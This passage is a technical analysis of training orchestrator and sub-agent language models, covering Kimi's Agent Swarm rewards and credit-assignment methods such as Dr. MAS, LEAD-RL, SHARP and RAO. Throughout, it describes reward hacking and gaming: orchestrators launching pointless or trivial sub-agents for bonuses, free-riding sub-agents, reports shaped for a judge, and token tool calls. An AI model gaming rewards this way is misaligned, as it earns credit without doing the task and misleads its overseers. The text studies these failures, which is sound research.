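The table shows four possible runs on the bus question. All four reach the right recommendation, so $r_{\text{perf}}$ is 1 in each. The other numbers are invented for illustration. $r_{\text{parallel}}$ is the number of sub-agents divided by ten, $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the share of sub-agents that complete their tasks (zero if there are no sub-agents), and each weight is 0.2 when in use.

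| What the orchestrator does | Reward with $r_{\text{parallel}}$ only | Reward with both auxiliary terms | Reward after annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives three sub-agents useful tasks, and all finish | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Gives ten sub-agents vague tasks, and one finishes | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Gives ten sub-agents trivial tasks, and all finish | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

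With only the bonus for creating sub-agents, the average reward is 1.115. The sensible division into three parts scores below this average, so the update makes it less likely, while both wasteful runs get a positive advantage. The bonus, meant to counter serial collapse, therefore encourages spurious parallelism. Adding $r_{\text{finish}}$ raises the sensible run above the one with vague tasks, but the run with trivial tasks now scores highest, because $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards finishing a task even if the task was unnecessary.

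Annealing helps when the useless work also harms the answer. Suppose that launching ten pointless sub-agents clutters the orchestrator's context and lowers its chance of success from 70% to 60%. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.2 and no reward for finishing, launching them has an expected reward of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for working alone. Once $\lambda_1$ falls below 0.1, working alone has the higher expected reward, and training starts to discourage the launches.

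The final column shows a weakness in this approach. If useless sub-agents don't affect the answer, all four runs earn the same reward after annealing and every advantage is zero. Training then no longer encourages the useless launches but doesn't discourage them, so a habit acquired early could survive. *Kimi K2.5* also mentions a separate reward for using fewer tokens. That might remove such habits if it counted the sub-agents' tokens, but the main text doesn't specify whether it does.

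The main text also omits the formulas for the two auxiliary rewards, their starting weights and the schedule for lowering them. It does not specify whether a program, a judge model or the sub-agent itself decides that the sub-agent has finished. If the sub-agent's own declaration were enough, a confident but empty report would count as success. The report also names spurious parallelism, but its main text does not measure how often the orchestrator did this before or after Moonshot added the second bonus.

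### Critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, using a measure that it calls critical steps. A run consists of stages. In each, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents, and it waits for the slowest of the group before going on. For a run with $T$ stages,

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of critical steps, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ (typically one), and $s_{i,t}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes in that stage. When no sub-agents run, the second term is zero.

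If the orchestrator launches four sub-agents in one stage and they take 6, 6, 6 and 30 steps, the stage takes $1 + 30 = 31$ critical steps. Dividing the same 48 steps evenly gives each sub-agent 12 and reduces the stage to $1 + 12 = 13$ critical steps. Adding ten idle sub-agents to the uneven division would leave it at 31, since the slowest sub-agent would still need 30 steps.

So launching agents that do no useful work neither helps nor hurts the orchestrator under this measure, provided that they finish before the slowest agent, because it measures waiting time and not total work. A team with a hundred sub-agents that take 12 steps each has the same value of 13 as the team with four, although its sub-agents do 25 times as much work.

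The limit also does not distinguish between dividing the work better and doing less of it. For example, the sub-agent that needed 30 steps may have been looking for tests of electric buses on steep roads in winter. The orchestrator could divide that search among several sub-agents, but it would save more steps by asking only for the rated range. Only $r_{\text{perf}}$ can penalise that choice, and only if the evaluation of the final answer depends on the winter figures.

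A way of dividing work that suits independent questions may fail when the answer to one question determines the next. For example, an orchestrator that must find out which buses are on offer before looking up their range has to run two stages, and the lengths of the longest branch in each stage are added together. If each of those branches takes 12 steps, the run takes 26 critical steps, however many sub-agents take part.

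To encourage the orchestrator to delegate, Moonshot built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others involved several lines of reasoning whose results were combined only late in the task. The researchers also added tasks based on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading many files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel.

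*Kimi K2.5* presents parallel work as something the orchestrator learns to use where it helps. But the auxiliary reward encourages parallel work and the tasks favour it, so the results are better evidence that an orchestrator can learn to delegate suitable work than that it can recognise work it should do itself.

### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compared K2.5 with and without the swarm on three benchmarks. BrowseComp questions require long web searches, and WideSearch tasks require collecting many separate facts. Moonshot's own Swarm Bench covers web searches, mass downloads, reading more than a hundred documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The table also includes the later K2.6 on BrowseComp, as reported in Moonshot AI's announcement *Kimi K2.6*.

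| Model and benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | not given | 79.0 |
| K2.5, Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not given | 58.3 |
| K2.6, BrowseComp | not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |

The swarm gained 17.8 percentage points on BrowseComp, 6.3 on WideSearch and 16.7 on Swarm Bench. Moonshot AI designed Swarm Bench's tasks to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is unsurprising. In the swarm's BrowseComp runs, Moonshot allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each sub-agent 100, according to its announcement *Kimi K2.5*. The orchestrator therefore had to leave most of the searching to the sub-agents.

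The gain of 17.8 points overstates the benefit of working as a team, because a single agent on a long search can fail by filling its context window. With context management, which here means discarding the earlier history when the window gets too full, K2.5 scored 74.9 without any sub-agents. This reduces the swarm's lead to 3.5 points. *Kimi K2.5* describes the swarm as a form of context management too, since each sub-agent passes on only the important parts of its notes. On that view, much of the swarm's advantage comes from having more context to work with.

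The swarm has a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with larger speedups at higher target scores. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's grew from about 0.6 to 1.6 times that value. The swarm's time therefore rose by a factor of about 2.7, although *Kimi K2.5* calls it nearly constant.

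The announcement reports a 3 to 4.5-fold reduction in critical steps, and the technical report gives the same figure for execution time. These measures can differ, because one step may be a quick search and another a long piece of writing. Neither measures cost, and Moonshot AI tells its users that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks.

*SwarmBench* (2026) independently tested K2.5 and other models as orchestrators, measuring the average number of sub-agents running at once and the time saved compared with doing the same work sequentially. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes such differences to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, such as whether agents wait unnecessarily or repeat what another has done. This fits the worry that training taught K2.5 more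 about launching sub-agents than about dividing work well, but the models also differ in other ways, so this one comparison cannot show whether the reward is responsible.

The main text of the technical report doesn't compare the swarm with a prompted team that has the same sub-agents and tools but an orchestrator without this training. It compares the swarm with a single agent, which has no sub-agents and doesn't draw on any learned skill at delegating, so the effect of training the orchestrator can't be separated from the effect of having sub-agents. Moonshot does show that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, so the orchestrator did improve on the training tasks. It remains unknown how much of the final gain a good prompt could have produced.

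The main text also reports no experiment that trains the sub-agents alongside the orchestrator, so Moonshot's case for freezing them rests on a plausible argument about credit assignment and stability, and on the fact that its swarm works.

On its help page, Moonshot AI reports BrowseComp scores of 15.9% for a single agent and 33.3% for the swarm, with the swarm taking about 40% fewer critical steps. Both scores are less than half those in the technical report. They may come from an earlier model or different limits, but the company doesn't explain the difference there. The report's figures are safer to use because they are better described.

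### K2.6 and K3

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026, raising the maximum from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. In one demonstration, the model launched 100 sub-agents to match a person's CV to 100 jobs in California and write a separate version of the CV for each. That job splits easily because the applications hardly depend on one another. The council's question is harder to split, because the answer about routes changes which buses the council should price.

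On BrowseComp, K2.6's swarm led a single agent with context management by 3.1 points, slightly less than K2.5's swarm had, though Moonshot AI called the new swarm a qualitative leap. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8 without the swarm, above the 79.0 that K2.5 had scored with it. Moonshot didn't explain in the announcement how it trained the new orchestrator or whether the sub-agents stayed frozen.

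In Claw Groups, a preview feature, K2.6 coordinates people and agents that may run on any model. It assigns tasks according to each agent's skills and tools, and reassigns them when an agent stalls or fails. This is a harder test of a trained orchestrator than the original swarm, because what it learned about one fixed kind of sub-agent may be wrong for another, and its helpers may no longer have roughly the same strengths as it does.

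K3, released in July 2026, now runs Agent Swarm. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 sub-agents at once, but leaves the details of training to a technical report. The abstract of that report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks without mentioning the swarm. Independent study notes by Diogenes, *Kimi K3*, describe a further stage in which Moonshot trained nine specialists, divided by domain and reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. If the notes are accurate, this is distillation from several teachers, as with the students described earlier, but the teachers were separate experts rather than members of a team working on one task.

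K3 also weakens the argument that a swarm is needed because a long search won't fit in one agent's context. Its context window holds a million tokens, about four times as many as K2.5's. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with the full window and no context management, higher than K2.6 scored with its swarm. K3 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so the larger window doesn't explain the whole improvement. But if a single agent can fit a whole search in its context, it has less need for sub-agents, and the case for a team depends more on speed.

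### What freezing rules out

Frozen sub-agents cannot learn to tailor their reports to what the orchestrator favors rather than to the task. If the orchestrator favors confident reports, no update makes the sub-agents write more of them. The two levels also cannot co-adapt, although the orchestrator may come to rely on the sub-agents' fixed habits.

This protection has limits. The saved copy may already have learned to sound convincing in earlier training, and freezing preserves that habit. The orchestrator still learns to satisfy whatever scores its final answer, and spurious parallelism shows that it can find ways to earn reward without doing better work. It could also learn to pass on the reports that a judge model will score highly. The sub-agents also stay frozen only while the orchestrator trains. *Kimi K2.5* describes the sub-agents in its tests as based on K2.5, so if they run on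 the released weights, training has changed them along with the orchestrator, though not through any reward for their own work as sub-agents.

Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to serve the orchestrator better. The orchestrator can learn to mention the hills and the winter in its instructions, to ask for the source of every figure, or to give the same question to two sub-agents and compare the results. These methods compensate only for weaknesses that show in the reports or the final score. If a sub-agent reads in the brochure that the range assumes mild weather, but leaves this out because nobody asked, it will keep leaving it out however long the orchestrator trains.

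## Assigning credit when orchestrator and sub-agents are trained together

Joint training updates the sub-agents as well as the orchestrator, so the sub-agent that left out the brochure's note about mild weather could learn to include it. But developers must then determine how much each report contributed to the team's success or failure. Moonshot avoided this problem by freezing its sub-agents.

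### One reward for the whole team

The simplest method gives every agent the team's score. Suppose the bus team attempts its question four times and the recommendations score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the group-relative formula gives every agent an advantage of +1 in the two successful runs and −1 in the two failed ones.

In the first successful run, one sub-agent found a test of the same bus on icy hills, which settled the question. Another sent a history of the manufacturer, which the orchestrator ignored. Both reports get +1, so training reinforces the useless one as strongly as the decisive one. In one of the failed runs, a sub-agent also found the test on icy hills, but the orchestrator overlooked it. That report gets −1, although it contained what the team needed.

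In principle these errors cancel out over many runs. The company history doesn't affect the score, so it turns up in failed runs as often as in successful ones, and its positive and negative updates add up to roughly zero. For any behaviour $b$ that has no effect on the advantage $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b)] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b)] = 0$$

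where $\pi_\theta(b)$ is the probability of $b$ under the current weights. The last factor is always zero, because making one behaviour more likely makes the others less likely. The winter test turns up more often in successful runs, so its updates add up to a push in its favour.

The cancellation can take many runs, though. Suppose a behaviour appears in half of $N$ runs, and about half of all runs succeed. The measured difference in success rate between runs with the behaviour and runs without it then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. An effect of size $d$ is twice the standard error once $N$ reaches about $4/d^2$. By that standard, it takes about 44 runs to detect a behaviour that raises the team's chance of success by 30 percentage points, and about 4,400 to detect one that raises it by 3 points. When a run has more decisions, each one tends to have less effect on the result.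 If each has a tenth of the effect, it takes a hundred times as many runs to identify which ones helped.

Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this credit diffusion. Zhang argues for it informally, without a proof or a rate. The survey adds that contributions are very uneven, since one objection to a bad plan can turn a 1,500-step run from failure to success but gets the same advantage as routine messages. Most of the academic methods it covers train on runs of up to about a hundred steps, so their results may overstate how well credit assignment would work in a team the size of Moonshot's.

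A shared reward also permits free-riding. If the other sub-agents usually find enough evidence, one sub-agent's empty report scores about as well as a useful one, so training barely favours the useful one. Any small disadvantage to doing the work, such as the risk of a badly formatted report, can then push the sub-agent towards doing less.

### A separate baseline for each agent

Some of the instability in joint training comes from the baseline. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, point out that agents with different roles take part in different runs, so the average score across all runs can be a poor baseline for any one agent.

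Suppose three runs out of four succeed. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives an advantage of +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. The team calls its search agent once in one of the successful runs and three times in the failed run, where it struggled to find evidence. The search agent's four outputs get +0.58, −1.73, −1.73 and −1.73, an average of −1.15. Training then takes a large step that makes three of these outputs less likely.

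Feng and colleagues derive how much this inflates the updates. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all runs. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities for agent $k$, counting a run's reward once for every output that the agent wrote in it. The average squared size of the agent's gradient grows with the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

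apart from a correction term that they expect to be small. In the example, $\mu_k$ is 0.25 and the factor is 2.33. Their remedy is to compute the advantage from the agent's own statistics:

$$A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R$ is the run's reward. The factor becomes 1. Each of the search agent's outputs now gets +1.73 if it came from the successful run and −0.58 if it came from the failed one, and these values average to zero over all the outputs.

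They tested this on two kinds of team. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes a solution and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, calls a search agent if so, and then has an answer agent write the response. The agents either shared weights or had separate models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six sets of problems for the mathematics team and seven sets of questions for the search team.

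| Task and model size | Weights in the team | Single agent | Team with a common baseline | Team with a baseline per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | Separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | Shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
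| Search, 3 billion | Separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

In the last row, the team with a common baseline learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to oversized gradients. The team scored far below a single agent, so training had created a coordination failure. Giving each agent its own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, giving each its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9, and doing both raised it to 43.8.

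The abstract reports relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search across all four configurations of each task. Most of the search gain comes from the one configuration that collapsed. The other three gained about 1.8 percentage points on average. The method therefore seems to add a few points in ordinary cases and much more when training would otherwise collapse.

This instability is weak evidence of credit diffusion, although Zhang cites it as such. The search team took at most four turns, and the remedy changes only the scale and centre of the updates. Using a separate baseline for each agent still gives all three searches in the failed run the same advantage, regardless of which was good. Feng and colleagues themselves list credit assignment across agents and turns as an unsolved source of instability.

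### A judged mark for each sub-agent

Developers can score the sub-agents' work directly to tell good reports from bad ones within a run. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) train an orchestrator and a sub-agent as separate models, using a method called M-GRPO. The orchestrator plans and writes the answer, and the sub-agent searches the web and reads pages whenever the orchestrator calls it.

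An output in an invalid format scores zero. For a valid one, the orchestrator's reward is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the correctness of the final answer. The sub-agent's reward for a valid report is

$$R_S = 0.1 + 0.4\, r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{expert}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the correctness of the orchestrator's answer, and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is a language model's assessment of how well the sub-agent carried out its sub-task.

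Suppose this judge gives the winter test 0.9 and useless reports 0.2. If the four reports below were the whole group, their rewards and advantages would be:

| Report | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Winter test, successful run | 0.95 | +1.41 |
| Company history, successful run | 0.60 | +0.09 |
| Winter test, failed run | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Useless report, failed run | 0.20 | −1.41 |

The decisive report is now reinforced much more strongly than the useless one. But the company history still scores slightly higher than the winter test that the orchestrator overlooked. A correct final answer is worth 0.4, so a good report from a failed run outscores a bad one from a successful run only if the judge's marks differ by more than 0.8.

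Hong and colleagues call the balance between the 0.4 and 0.5 weights crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer penalizes the sub-agent for the orchestrator's mistakes, while with too much on the judge's score, the sub-agent can learn to raise that score without improving the result. The argument is sensible, but their ablations don't vary these weights.

The number of sub-agent reports also varies between runs, which makes it awkward to assemble training batches of a fixed size. Hong and colleagues fix the number at eight per run by duplicating random reports when there are fewer and dropping some when there are more. With eight runs per question, each question contributes 64 sub-agent reports. If a run has only two reports, each counts four times on average, whereas each report in a run with eight counts once. The version with a fixed number of reports earned higher rewards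 in training than an earlier implementation without one. That earlier version also trained on data from outdated weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplicating and dropping reports.

### Filtering the team's credit

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, use a judge differently. Their method, LEAD-RL, trains one model that acts as both orchestrator and sub-agent under different instructions. The only reward is for a correct final answer, and the orchestrator gets the ordinary team advantage. A judge labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label decides whether the report keeps the team advantage. In the example with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the result is:

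| Label of the report | In a successful run | In a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

So training no longer penalizes the winter test in the failed run or reinforces a misleading report that the orchestrator happened to correct.

The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the sub-agent's instructions, its report and excerpts of what its tools returned. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's final answer or the verdict on it, because Wu and colleagues want it to assess what the report could contribute to the research. If its input showed that the team had failed, the judge might mark down a good report for a mistake the orchestrator made afterwards, and its labels would then repeat the errors of the shared reward.

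A report can be helpful without containing the answer, for example by ruling out a plausible alternative with good evidence. A bare guess is neutral even when it matches the reference answer, and so is an honest report that a search found nothing. A report is harmful only if it makes a materially misleading claim. If the judge's confidence in its label is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral.

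These cautious rules leave much of the original problem unsolved. The company history is neutral, so it keeps its +1 in a successful run. Before reinforcement learning, the judge found 27.1% of the reports on BrowseComp helpful and 12.9% harmful. The other 60% were neutral and would have kept the shared signal.

Wu and colleagues also limit how strongly sub-agents influence the update. A report's final advantage is

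$$A_S = \frac{w}{\max(1, n)}\; g$$

where $g$ is the value from the table for a run with that team advantage, $n$ is the number of reports in the run whose $g$ is not zero, and $w$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training. With three such reports early in training, each gets about ±0.13, compared with ±1 for the orchestrator. An orchestrator therefore can't increase the total weight of the sub-agents' updates by launching more of them.

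### Removing one agent at a time

Developers can also estimate a report's contribution without asking a judge, by checking whether the team would have succeeded without it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases its method, SHARP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. For a team $\mathcal{N}$, let $v(S)$ be the score that a subset $S$ of the agents would achieve. The Shapley value of agent $m$ is

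$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal{N}|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal{N}|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{m\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of agent $m$ is how much the score rises when $m$ joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Computing it exactly would require testing every possible subset of agents, so SHARP approximates it with a single comparison for each sub-agent. It masks the sub-agent's part in a finished run, leaves the other agents' work unchanged, and subtracts the score without the sub-agent from the score with it.

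The approximation can differ a lot from the Shapley value. If two sub-agents both find the winter test and either report would be enough for the team to succeed, the Shapley value gives each of them 0.5. SHARP gives each of them zero, because removing one report still leaves the other. An orchestrator that asks two sub-agents the same question as a check would earn no credit from this term when they agree. If the team instead needs two different reports to succeed, the Shapley value is again 0.5 each, but SHARP gives each of them 1.

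The comparison also can't show how the run would have gone if the orchestrator had not delegated the task. Zhang considers this a general difficulty in assigning credit for delegation, because a team that launches a sub-agent produces no record of what it would have done without one.

Each agent's reward in SHARP combines the team's result, this removal credit, and a score for making valid tool calls. The orchestrator's removal credit is the average of its sub-agents' positive credits, multiplied by a constant, so useless sub-agents lower it. SHARP then compares each agent's reward only with that agent's rewards in other runs, much as Feng and colleagues do.

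Suppose the team's result and the removal credit each have a weight of 1, and the tool score is left out. A sub-agent that is decisive in one of two successful runs, useless in the other and irrelevant in two failed runs has rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Its advantages are about +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the decisive report is reinforced five times as strongly as the useless one. But a sub-agent whose reports never matter has rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and still gets an advantage of +1 in each successful run. The removal credit helps training distinguish a sub-agent's good runs from its bad ones, but it doesn't penalize a sub-agent that is useless every time.

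*Who Deserves the Reward?* tests SHARP on four sets of multi-step search or reasoning questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model in every role. SHARP averages 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, an earlier method that trains one model in both roles with a shared outcome reward, and 27.89 for a single agent trained by GRPO. The lead over MATPO ranges from 0.19 points on FRAMES to 3.76 on MuSiQue. The abstract gives an average improvement of 14.05% over multi-agent methods, but the relative gain over MATPO, the best of them, is 5.7%. Part of the lead over MATPO may come from the separate baselines, which helped the teams in *Dr. MAS* without any change to the reward. The share of sub-agents that harmed the result fell only from 5.48% to 4.40%.

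*COLLATOR* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the orchestrator's plan, changing which roles it assigns, how much capacity each worker has, or which workers depend on one another. As with SHARP, assigning credit this way improves accuracy modestly, by 1.24 points on the broad MMLU exam, 0.92 on GSM8K and 0.79 on AQuA's algebra problems. It also cuts the workers' tokens by 10% to 32%.

### Joint training against training the orchestrator alone

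Wu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They first fine-tuned Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion weights of which about 5 billion are active at a time, on example transcripts. They then trained three versions of this checkpoint by reinforcement learning on the same data and tested them on BrowseComp. Like Moonshot, they measured waiting time in critical steps.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
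|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Joint, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Joint, filtered credit | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Joint training with shared credit beat training the orchestrator alone by only 0.61 points, and both versions did worse than the checkpoint they started from. When the judge filtered the credit, joint training increased its lead over orchestrator-only training to 3.10 points. On this evidence, how the sub-agents receive credit matters more than whether they are trained.

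Changes in the reports support the same conclusion. With shared credit, the proportion of helpful reports fell by six points and that of harmful ones rose slightly, as one would expect if training reinforces whatever appears in a successful run. The rise in helpful reports under filtered credit is weaker evidence, because the training used labels from the same rubric. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, but it is only 0.99 points over the starting checkpoint, and Wu and colleagues give no error margins.

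Most of the improvement in the team score came from the earlier fine-tuning. Before any of this training, Ling-3-Flash scored 59.0% on its own and 58.0% as a team, so teamwork didn't help it. The fine-tuned checkpoint scored 72.5% as a team, and the full training raised that only to 73.5%. The fully trained model scored 66.5% on its own, so training did teach it to benefit from delegation.

Filtering had a larger effect on the length of the work. The team of agents used about 40% fewer critical steps than the starting checkpoint, although the reward didn't favour speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that reliable reports save the orchestrator from searching again, but they didn't measure this directly. In the longest training run, critical steps began to rise faster after about 50 updates, with no lasting gain in correctness, so the reduction may not last if training continues.

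Hong and colleagues found a clearer advantage for joint training. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights of which about 3 billion are active at a time. They first taught both agents the required output formats, then either trained both further or froze the sub-agent. Joint training stayed ahead on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. During training, the joint team earned the highest reward, followed by the team with a frozen sub-agent and then the single agent.

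These results appear as curves without exact scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Joint training also had information that the other team lacked, because only a sub-agent that is learning can use the judge's marks. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of updating the sub-agent from the value of the extra feedback.

The two studies disagree about training the orchestrator alone. In one, this did better than a single agent, but in the other it did worse than the system had done before training. A possible reason is that Wu's team began from a checkpoint that had already learned to delegate from examples, so further training had less to improve and more to damage. Both studies come from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Both also concern web research, so it is unclear whether their results extend to programming or long written work.

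The main comparisons in *Dr. MAS* and *Who Deserves the Reward?* don't include a team in which only the orchestrator trains, so they don't show the effect of freezing the sub-agents. One result in *Dr. MAS* does suggest that the top agent matters most. With a 7-billion-weight verifier, replacing the other two models with 3-billion-weight ones barely changed accuracy and cut the cost of running the team by 41.8%. But all three agents had trained together, so this result is about the size of the sub-agents, not about freezing them.

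### More signal and more to exploit

Zhang sorts the rewards in this literature into eight families and names the main risk of each:

| What the reward scores | Main risks |
|---|---|
| The team's final result | Credit diffusion and free-riding |
| Each agent's own result | Agents do well on easy sub-tasks or do little |
| How well an agent fills its role | The criteria don't fit the role |
| Single steps of the work | Unneeded steps, or steps shaped to suit the scorer |
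| Tool calls | Redundant calls or invented successes |
| The outcome of a debate, or a verifier's opinion | Collusion with the verifier and needless messages |
| Orchestration, such as the time saved | Pointless parallel work |
| A weighted mix of these | One part drowns out the others |

The survey also lists eight levels at which a reward or credit can be assigned, from coarsest to finest: the whole team, the orchestrator's decisions, roles, agents, turns, messages, tool calls and single tokens. Of its 84 entries, 23 assign it to agents and only two to messages. The labels in *From Delegation to Coordination* are close to the message level, since each applies to one report.

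A finer reward can show which part of a run was good, but an agent may be able to raise each added score without helping the team. Zhang notes that only the final result is tied to the truth, and suggests this may be why methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines. The survey treats this as a hypothesis because the studies use different tasks and baselines. One of its two examples of large gains from a simple reward is *Dr. MAS*, where much of the gain came from comparison with a baseline that had collapsed.

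The benefit of these credit methods has better support than the danger that sub-agents will learn to exploit their scores. Filtering credit added 2.49 points over shared credit in *From Delegation to Coordination*, and SHARP added 1.75 points over MATPO. None of the four studies directly tested for exploitation, but their formulas show where it could happen.

In M-GRPO, half of the sub-agent's reward depends on the judge, so a report that the judge rates highly earns more reward even if the orchestrator can't use it. SHARP's removal credit is harder to exploit because it depends on whether the final answer matches the reference. Its tool score is easier to exploit because it averages the validity of an agent's calls and is zero if there are none. A sub-agent that needs no tool can therefore still raise its reward by making one trivial valid call.

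Filtering credit with labels can have almost the same effect as rewarding the label, although Wu and colleagues say that their labels filter credit and do not add a reward. With a shared reward, a style of report that always gets the label "helpful" but never affects the result would get +1 in successful runs and −1 in failed ones, which average to zero. With the filter, it would get +1 and 0, an average of +0.5 before the weighting, so the updates would no longer cancel out and training would reinforce the style. The judge sees the reference answer and the tool results, which should make such a style harder for a sub-agent to find.

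## Training one model to fill every position in a recursive team

LEAD-RL uses one model as both orchestrator and sub-agent, but its teams have only two levels. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), by Gandhi and colleagues, puts one model at every node of a tree and lets the model choose the tree's depth and shape during the run. RAO scores each node on its own task, so a sub-agent can receive credit even when the whole run fails.

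### Launching a child agent

Each agent works in a Python notebook. At every step it writes a sentence or two of reasoning and a block of code, and the notebook returns whatever the code prints. Code that launches a child can specify the form of the answer, such as a number or a list, and store the result in a variable. In the bus example, the sub-agent in charge of routes could get both distances back as numbers and compare them in code.

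The parent gives the child different information depending on the task. In a crafting game, it names an item and a quantity, and the child works from the parent's inventory. With a long document, it passes on an instruction and a piece of the text. In web research, it passes on only an instruction. The prompts already encourage delegation, with the phrase "highly recommended" in the one for the crafting game, so training improves a skill that the model has already been told to use.

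### The reward at each node

For a node with task $X$ and transcript $\tau_X$, the reward is

$$R(X,\tau_X) = s(X,\tau_X) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c,\tau_c)$$

Here $s$ is a verdict between 0 and 1 on how well a node did its own task, and $C(X)$ is the set of the node's immediate children. The second term, the delegation bonus, is $\lambda$ times the children's success rate, or zero if there are no children. A program or a judge model can supply the verdict. If neither is available, the root's result can be used instead.

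Subtracting the leave-one-out baseline, the other trees' average root reward, gives the advantage:

$$A(\tau^{(g)}) = R(\tau^{(g)}) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} R_{\text{root}}^{(g')}$$

where $\tau^{(g)}$ is any transcript in tree $g$, and $G$ is the number of trees, eight in the experiments.

With $\lambda$ at 0.4, a root can earn the following rewards:

| What happens | Own success | Children's success rate | Reward |
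|---|---|---|---|
| Root succeeds and all children succeed | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Root succeeds without delegating | 1 | no children | 1.0 |
| Root fails but all children succeed | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Root and all children fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A root that fails although all its children succeed still scores 0.4 from the bonus. If the roots of three other trees score 1.4, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.467 and the failed root's advantage is −0.067, so training slightly discourages its behavior. If all three score 0, its advantage is +0.4, and training reinforces a run that did not solve the task. While success is rare, the bonus can therefore reward a model for handing out sub-tasks that are easy to complete, whether or not they help.

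The bonus can also favour delegation when working alone would succeed more often. Suppose a root succeeds in 60% of runs when it works alone and 30% when it delegates, and its children succeed 90% of the time. Delegating then has an expected reward of $0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.66$, compared with 0.60 for working alone.

These consequences follow from the formula, but Gandhi and colleagues don't report whether they occurred. They did observe a cruder version in one comparison on the crafting game, where they replaced the children's success rate with the number of successful children and kept $\lambda$ at 0.4. A root that failed its own task would get a reward of 4 if its children had ten trivial successes, four times what it would get for solving the task alone. The model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success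 rate collapsed after step 40.

Training stayed stable for the 50 steps of the comparison when the bonus was the sub-agents' success rate. Dividing by the number of sub-agents removes the incentive to launch more of them, but agents still have an incentive to assign easy tasks, since one sub-agent that completes a trivial task earns its parent the full bonus. The comparison tracked the number of sub-agents but not the difficulty of their tasks, so it can't rule out this form of reward hacking.

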